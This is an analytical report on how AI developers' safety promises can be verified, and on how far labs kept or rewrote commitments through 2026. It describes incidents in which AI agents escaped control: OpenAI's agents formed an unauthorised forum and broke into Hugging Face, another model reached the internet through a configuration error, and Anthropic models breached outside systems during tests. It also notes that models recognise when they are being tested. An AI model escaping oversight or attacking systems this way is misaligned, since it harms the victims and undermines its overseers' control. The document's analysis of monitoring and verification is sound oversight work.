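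Perret and colleagues simulated players who tend to copy whoever earns more. In a prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common one when checks were moderately expensive. Including this strategy increased cooperation at every cost they tried, even though the simulation also included a strategy designed to exploit it. It made little difference in assurance games without mistakes, because players who always cooperated and never checked did well.

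Checking less also reduces the feuds that mistakes cause under tit-for-tat, because a trusting player misses most accidental defections and so does not retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy raised cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2 to 3 per cent of moves. It also helped in assurance games when players made mistakes.

The danger is a partner that cooperates until checks become less frequent and then defects. If a player checks one round in four, such a partner can defect for about four rounds before the player finds out. If the player checks only one round in 25, the partner gets about 21 rounds of defection in a 50-round game. Such infrequent checks led to less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but more in games with a weaker temptation to defect.

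AI developers may have even more to fear from such a partner, because a few rounds of undetected cheating could decide the race. The stakes in Perret and colleagues' model are the same in every round, but in Gan's model the required monitoring more than doubles during the first two years of a pause, just when a good record would encourage the parties to check less. A good record may also mean only that cheating has not yet been worthwhile. Developers could reasonably do fewer routine checks, such as reviews of test reports, but they would need to keep checking anything that could quickly produce a decisive lead.

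### Chips and data centres

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to observe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers are building gigawatt-scale centres, which are a hundred times larger. The 10-megawatt threshold is based on one piece of open research, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility.

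The research group Epoch AI used business records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It located data centres holding just 15 per cent of the chips, but it searched only for the largest sites.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few firms can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, where they could cut the power as a last resort. They consider only technical feasibility, leaving aside law, commercial interests and national sovereignty. They don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's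 enforcement.

An outsider who can see a data centre can't tell what its chips are doing, since the same building can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. This makes limits on the pace of development hard to verify. Gan's common rule for racing labs and Zuckerberg's promise about Meta's compute both concern how a company divides its compute, which satellite images can't show.

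### Training runs and research

Inspectors need the company's cooperation to check a training run. They could measure power use and network traffic inside the data centre, or rerun part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Some, especially the checks on how developers use their chips, still need a lot of technical work before anyone can rely on them.

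Research is harder to observe because many new ideas need little equipment at first. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer that wants to surpass the best existing models eventually has to run bigger experiments, which are easier to notice.

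The people involved are often a better source of information than the equipment. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the skills that matter for frontier development. An agreement could reward those who report violations. The American securities regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, and companies could have several employees from different divisions certify in writing that no forbidden work is under way.

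Scher considers these measures easy to introduce, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. But as AI systems do more of the research, fewer employees may be able to notice and report a breach.

Scher also has in mind an agreement between governments that makes the research illegal. Companies that have made promises to one another can't search a rival's offices or threaten its staff with prison. But they could set up a channel for whistleblowers and agree not to punish anyone who uses it.

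### Safety tests and use inside the company

A developer can show fairly easily that it tested a model before release by handing over its records and letting someone else repeat the tests. Interpreting the results is harder. Scher notes that some models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. An inspector who confirms that a company ran the agreed tests therefore still cannot confirm that the model is safe.

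Outside evaluators often get only limited access to a model, few technical details and little time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. Rivals could then read the review, but an evaluator who works mainly from the company's own documents may not learn what they leave out.

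Outsiders know least about how a company uses AI internally. A developer can use an unreleased model for months, for example to speed up its own research, before rivals learn that it exists. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company acknowledged in August that it had noticed abnormal activity among its agents as early as May, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk : les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper* (2026). The day before that acknowledgement, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised forum and that 700 of them had attacked the platform. Outsiders could establish a good deal about what had happened, but only after the attack.

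### Evaluators with an employee's access

Outside evaluators who worked at OpenAI every day might have learned of the warning signs in May. Amodei's essay proposes such "embedded" evaluators. As a precedent, Scher describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to watch daily operations instead of relying on the operator's reports.

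Evaluators with access like an employee's could examine unreleased models, experiment records and internal incident reports, and ask staff about anything odd. They could check promises that leave no trace in a finished product, such as a limit on using AI to do AI research. How much they learn also depends on how long they stay. In a video recorded in May 2026, Wiblin described a tester who had spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic. That is about 6 per cent of a year, and a company could break promises during the rest of the year, when the tester is not there.

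The evaluator of a shared safety commitment also needs to report to the other parties, not just to the company it evaluates. It would be enough to tell them whether the company has kept the commitment, without revealing how it trains its models. The evaluator would need some independence too, since a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can replace a strict one. Fortune (2026) reported that AI labs want neutral, government-backed verification that a slowdown is happening, with every company under the same rules at the same time.

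### Rivals as testers

Competitors have strong reasons to look for faults in one another's models, and Musk has proposed making use of this. He suggested that AI companies give their rivals a week or two of early access to new models, Fortune reported in July 2026. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the rivals would test the models especially for deception and for assistance with biological or nuclear weapons, and they could publish any problem the developer failed to fix. The government would step in only if a company ignored serious warnings.

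In September Musk named the companies he wanted to include in the testing: his own, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese developers. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports his argument that companies would no longer be evaluating themselves. He conceded that the method might be imperfect and that his rivals had not accepted it.

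OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried something similar in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each found weaknesses in the other's models, but Anthropic also reported that one of OpenAI's models, o3, did at least as well as its own. The exercise shows that direct competitors can cooperate on testing and publish results that favour a rival. But the models had already been released, so neither company had to decide whether to let the other's findings delay a launch.

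Musk's version would put more at stake, because a rival could gain by exaggerating a fault just before a launch, and a developer could dismiss a real warning as sabotage. A neutral party would have to judge such disputes, or false alarms could destroy the arrangement. Early access also lets rivals see how capable a new system is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous.

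Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how the developer built it. They could show that the developer had released a model with a serious flaw, but not that it had exceeded a limit on the speed of development. A week or two of testing the finished model would come too late to detect months of risky use inside the company.

### The conflict between openness and security

A company may refuse inspections even if it intends to keep its word. Gan summarises a 2020 argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure rivals of compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who counts missiles may learn where they are. Similarly, an inspector who checks a training run may learn methods that would help a competitor, and each additional person with access to a company's systems could leak its model weights. Scher lists security leaks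 among the main risks of verification, alongside political repression and excessive surveillance.

Gan's model counts only the resources that countries spend on monitoring, so it leaves out the harm from leaked secrets. We can roughly gauge the importance of leaks by adding the expected loss from them to the price of monitoring. In Gan's original example, an agreement becomes impossible from the start if that price rises by about three quarters. Leaks would do further damage by helping the follower catch up faster, which shortens the response window.

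Monitoring could be designed to limit what inspectors learn. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and research documents and report only violations, such as the use of a forbidden training method, so no human inspector would need to see the rest. It would be difficult to prove to everyone that the system reviews the right code every time and judges it soundly. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic methods for verifying a training run without exposing its contents, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the details and costs of these methods still need work.

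The parties can also choose measurements that reveal little. Counting chips reveals much less than inspecting the training code, and satellite images require no access. The parties can also send neutral inspectors instead of rivals. States have agreed to quite intrusive inspections in treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, although Scher notes that no member has yet used this power.

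These replies are most convincing for chips and data centres. They also work fairly well for safety tests, because a company can let others test a model without revealing how it was built. They are weakest for research, where inspectors often need the information the company most wants to protect. Automated review might eventually change that, but developers can't yet rely on it.

### Which promises are cheap to check?

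The cost of checking differs greatly between the promises that developers might make:

| Promise | Main evidence | Cost of checking today |
|---|---|---|
| Not to release a model before an agreed date | The release itself | Almost nothing |
| To build no data centre above an agreed size | Satellite images and chip sales | Low for large sites |
| To run agreed tests before release | Test records and repeated tests | Moderate |
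| To keep training below a compute limit | Measurements inside data centres | High, with some methods unfinished |
| To report every incident | Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers | High |
| To limit the internal use of unreleased models | Internal records and embedded evaluators | High |
| To avoid certain kinds of research | Code review, interviews and whistleblowers | Very high |

Developers need more patience to keep a promise when breaches are harder to detect. A δ of 0.53 is enough if rivals would notice nine breaches in ten, but δ has to be at least 0.91 if they would notice only one in ten. The developer in the earlier example, with a δ of 0.76, would keep its promise only if a breach had at least a 32 per cent chance of being detected in each round. It could plausibly keep a promise about release dates or large data centres, but a promise about secret research would probably also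 need a large forfeit.

Developers can sometimes replace a promise that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. Instead of promising to avoid dangerous research, they could agree to limit how many chips they have, which would restrict any research that depends on large experiments. This rule is cruder because it also restricts harmless work. It becomes less effective if better methods let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips. The parties would then have to keep lowering the limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it could eventually apply to data centres too small for anyone to find reliably.

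## Have developers kept the safety commitments they made?

AI companies have kept some of the public safety promises they have made since 2023, failed to keep others and rewritten several. Almost all the evidence comes from documents the companies published themselves, so it matters how reviewers decided whether a company had kept its word.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. They made these promises to the government rather than to one another, and nobody set up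 a way to monitor whether they were kept.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They looked for evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had satisfied each item, and counted only what the company itself had published. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and item and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

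On average, the companies satisfied 53 per cent of the items. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Scores also differed widely between promises:

| Promise | Points awarded, as a share of those available |
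|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Label or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

The companies did best on the commitments that demanded little of them. Wang and colleagues note that companies already have a market incentive to report what their models can do. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute, but only seven could show that they belonged to a forum that shares information about risks. Half of the companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they have no models that produce either.

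Low scores are harder to interpret, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish such proof. They also have good reason to keep the details of their weight security private, and some signatories hardly develop models. The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The higher figure can't be right if, as the paper also reports, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

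Some points were generous. For example, Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The July 2023 promises also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could sign without taking on any obligation.

A promise is easier to judge when the party that received it can see whether the company keeps it. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, almost six months later, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Wang and colleagues found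 that by the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute's American counterpart test their models. Companies may therefore act late on such promises, and a review at a single date can make them look better or worse than they are.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a meeting hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) adds Meta. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework explaining how they measure severe risks and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The deadline was the next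 summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't explain why these three frameworks, the best known, exist. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) reports that the other two companies adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Meta had published one by April 2025, when OpenAI drew on it to revise its own. In early 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such frameworks.

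In mid-2026, 16 months after the deadline, two signatories still had not published a full framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reviewed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published no framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. These are the clearest unmet promises in the record, because anyone can check whether a document exists. Being easy to check made no difference, since the companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

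A company can also publish a framework that doesn't restrain it. The institute had seven experts grade the companies on 37 indicators, and no company got more than a C+ overall. The grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, so the thresholds had no practical effect.

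OpenAI's 83 per cent from Wang and colleagues and its C from the institute measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for any public evidence that a company had done what it promised, while the institute's experts judged whether its practices were good enough. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, so its grades reflect a demanding view of what companies should do. The grades are poor evidence of whether a company kept its promises, except where the reviewers compare an old promise with a new one.

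### What happens if a rival is careless?

In one such comparison, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made their restraint depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

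In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

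Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. One problem is that if a careless rival has already made the harm likely, almost any further release adds little to the total risk. Several developers could each correctly reason this way about their own releases. If they also promise only to stay somewhat safer than the least careful company, that company largely determines how safe they all are.

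The clause has some value for rivals because OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, which would give them some warning. However, OpenAI decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes recommendations under the framework, but OpenAI's top management can reject them. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

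Google DeepMind's retreat is less well documented. The institute urged the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments. It could not determine which body there could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. On the company's reasons, Semafor reported that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators acted.

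Developers have also attached such conditions to their calls for restraint. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would support an option to slow down or pause. But each meant a pause in which many well-funded companies, including American and Chinese ones, would stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. None offered to go first, so each could keep waiting for the others. None defined what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

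### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The best-documented withdrawal from a safety commitment is Anthropic's. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models.

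Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that under the 2023 version, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI published its own clause about rivals six months later.

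Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also drops the earlier implied promise to pause development. Anthropic reasons that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

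Anthropic gave further reasons in a separate announcement. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger, but its models passed quick biology tests that did not settle whether they could help someone make a weapon. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest of the report's own security standards for model weights as "currently not possible".

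Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Not declaring it would have given outsiders a false picture of the risk. When a commitment penalizes a company for reporting that it has crossed a threshold, it can encourage the hidden breaches it is supposed to prevent.

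The new policy contains conditional commitments about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of large research teams, with a looser rule for improvements in safeguards generally:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
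| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | To delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and covers the situation in which competition makes restraint hardest. Just one careless developer can release Anthropic from the duty in the second row. Both duties to delay also apply only if Anthropic finds "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often have too little information. These promises would therefore bind more often if developers could monitor one another better.

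Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default for future safeguards. It used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This resembles a change from tit-for-tat to suspicious tit-for-tat. The comparison doesn't extend to current safeguards, which Anthropic promised to maintain whatever its rivals do.

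Anthropic made the change because of what it expected rivals to do, not in response to a breach. It writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen", though OpenAI's clause had already given it some reason for doubt. In an assurance game, acting on such an expectation can be a sensible response to low confidence, but it also gives other developers a reason to have less confidence.

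Critics disagree about how much was lost. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying the whole policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome its new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. But they note that many people had believed the pause commitment was binding, that Anthropic had not corrected them, and that the company still largely assesses its own work.

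The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, though he considers it more honest to break them officially now than silently later. Announcing the change still comes too late for anyone who had already relied on the commitments, such as an employee who joined because of them.

Anthropic softened the change somewhat in April 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments about competitors do not cover. In February, April and July, Anthropic also revised the policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research. Some changes increased oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to approve outside reviewers.

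In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers at this level did not depend much on theft. That may well be right, but when a company changes a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

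### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, both companies held back work they could have continued. OpenAI's restraint is the better test of whether a developer kept an earlier promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at Critical, its highest danger level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI found that its model Astra might be at this level for cyberattacks. By then it also knew that another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face.

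Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced new safety practices on 18 August. The company had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

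In September another model got onto the live internet during training by exploiting a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

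Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

| Restraint | What came before it | Did an earlier promise call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training in August | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly, through the rule on halting development |
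| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in September | A model reached the internet during training | Not clearly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | In general terms, since it promised adequate safeguards before release |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and pauses some training | Break-ins during its own tests | No, though it had said it would consider pausing |

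Only the shelved release looks much like a kept promise to test a model and delay it if the tests go badly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The other pauses followed incidents, and a company whose agents have attacked outsiders has reasons to stop even if it never promised to, since it may face lawsuits, lose customers or be unable to control its own research.

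It is also unclear whether the August pause satisfied the rule on halting development. The rule lets work resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judges when it has done so. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework just as the rule was about to restrict the company for the first time, though the rewrite could make the rule stricter.

These actions still required sacrifices. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Neither company waited for its rivals to pause, which counts against the claim that no developer can slow down alone. But the August training pause lasted two weeks, less than 3 per cent of the 18-month race in Gan's example, so it doesn't show that a company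 would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

How much such a pause should raise a rival's confidence depends on how likely an opportunistic developer, which keeps only the promises that suit it, would have been to pause too. Suppose the rival initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be opportunistic or reliable, meaning that it keeps every promise. If an opportunistic developer would have paused in 20 per cent of such cases, a pause raises the chance that the developer is reliable from 50 to 83 per cent. After a public incident, an opportunistic developer might pause in 80 per cent of cases, and a pause would raise the chance only to 56 per cent. A company that stopped at a danger threshold before anything had gone wrong would therefore give its rivals much better evidence.

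### Would they have done it anyway?

To show that a safety commitment works, one would have to know what the company would have done without it. The best evidence so far concerns Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests to meet its own standard, and it activated them as promised. The commitment plausibly changed Anthropic's conduct, but the account comes from the company itself, which might have built similar filters anyway to protect its reputation.

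Outsiders sometimes can't settle even simple facts about a company's safety work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its framework in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. The evidence for OpenAI's new monitoring also comes from OpenAI. When it replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into the platform. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test already knowing what the attack looked like.

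New laws make it even harder to isolate the effect of promises. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its safety practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. A company that publishes a risk assessment may now be keeping a promise, obeying the law or both. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

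There are also few cases to judge from. A handful of companies train frontier models, they copy one another's policies, and very few have reached a point where keeping a promise to stop would seriously set them back. Each company also decides what to publish, so quiet breaches are less likely to become known than announced pauses.

Developers could make their next commitments easier to assess. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it. It would help even more if companies also published their existing practices on the day they sign, so that later reviewers have a fixed baseline.

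## What do the joint agreements now in place require?

By December 2026, frontier developers or their staff had taken part in five joint arrangements on AI safety, one of which was still a plan. All five date from the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. None limits how fast a developer may improve its models, and none has an announced penalty for breach.

| Arrangement | Parties | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty for breach | Terms of exit | Limits pace? |
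|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees, as individuals | None. Asks the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI | Nobody | None | None | No |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | The evaluators | None announced | None announced | Proposed only |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Expected to cover tests before release, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Not announced | Not announced | Not in the reported plans |
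| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company's auditor and board committee | None | None stated | No |
| Paris call for AI safety and security, November | Six countries and ten companies | Allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down failing systems | Independent testers, in part | Not announced | Not announced | No limit reported |

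### Two calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* binds no company, because employees signed it as individuals. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately across the whole frontier, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they don't want a pause, only the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

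The signers also disagree about what the tools should be. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form they should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies designed the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. The long list of names is good evidence that many insiders want the tools to exist, but we can't infer much from it about whether their employers could agree on when to use them.

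OpenAI supported the statement as a company too. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company responded that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which leaves the date open, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* contains one promise that a company could break. According to ABC News, Anthropic will give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same. This was a fairly small first step, because a company can host evaluators and still train its next model at full speed.

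The limit on the rate of progress remains a proposal. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed it with the words "Dario is right", and that Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. Neither man named a speed or a date, so nobody could show that either had broken his word.

None of the five arrangements is a mutually agreed framework for pacing, the firmer arrangement state lawmakers had already asked for. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies on 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, to set one up immediately.

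### Promises about safeguards

The companies that signed the White House accord promised four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the one-page text. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works and fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board is to receive all their reports.

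The companies' promises do not depend on one another's conduct. Under the accord, each is responsible for "its own technology", so a breach by Meta would not entitle OpenAI to drop its own auditor. This removes one excuse for copying a careless rival, but it also means a company cannot deter a breach by threatening to abandon its own commitments in response. The only clause that requires the companies to deal with one another is a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards.

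Rivals would also learn little from the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could use six different methods, making their findings hard to compare. Under the accord, each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, with no stated duty to tell anyone else.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, counted 308 words in the accord and no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to some. Members of the administration's AI task force met them on 3 December, and Reuters reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

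| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the promises much easier to check. From January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and silence would suggest that it doesn't have one. The promise about the board meeting is weaker because the companies will only "aim" to hold it by the date. Reuters mentions no consequence for missing a deadline.

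The companies may have a reason to meet the dates anyway, because ignoring their own deadlines would strengthen the case for a binding version of the accord. The accord doesn't commit anyone to legislation, and allows only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. But Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 4 October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

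Full compliance with these agreements would not slow any developer down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, developers race about as fast as before when audits of this kind come without a limit on speed.

The Paris call goes further in one respect, because its signatories agreed to shut down their systems when things go wrong to keep failures from spreading, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit. They also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, follow common technical standards, and disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks. The signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

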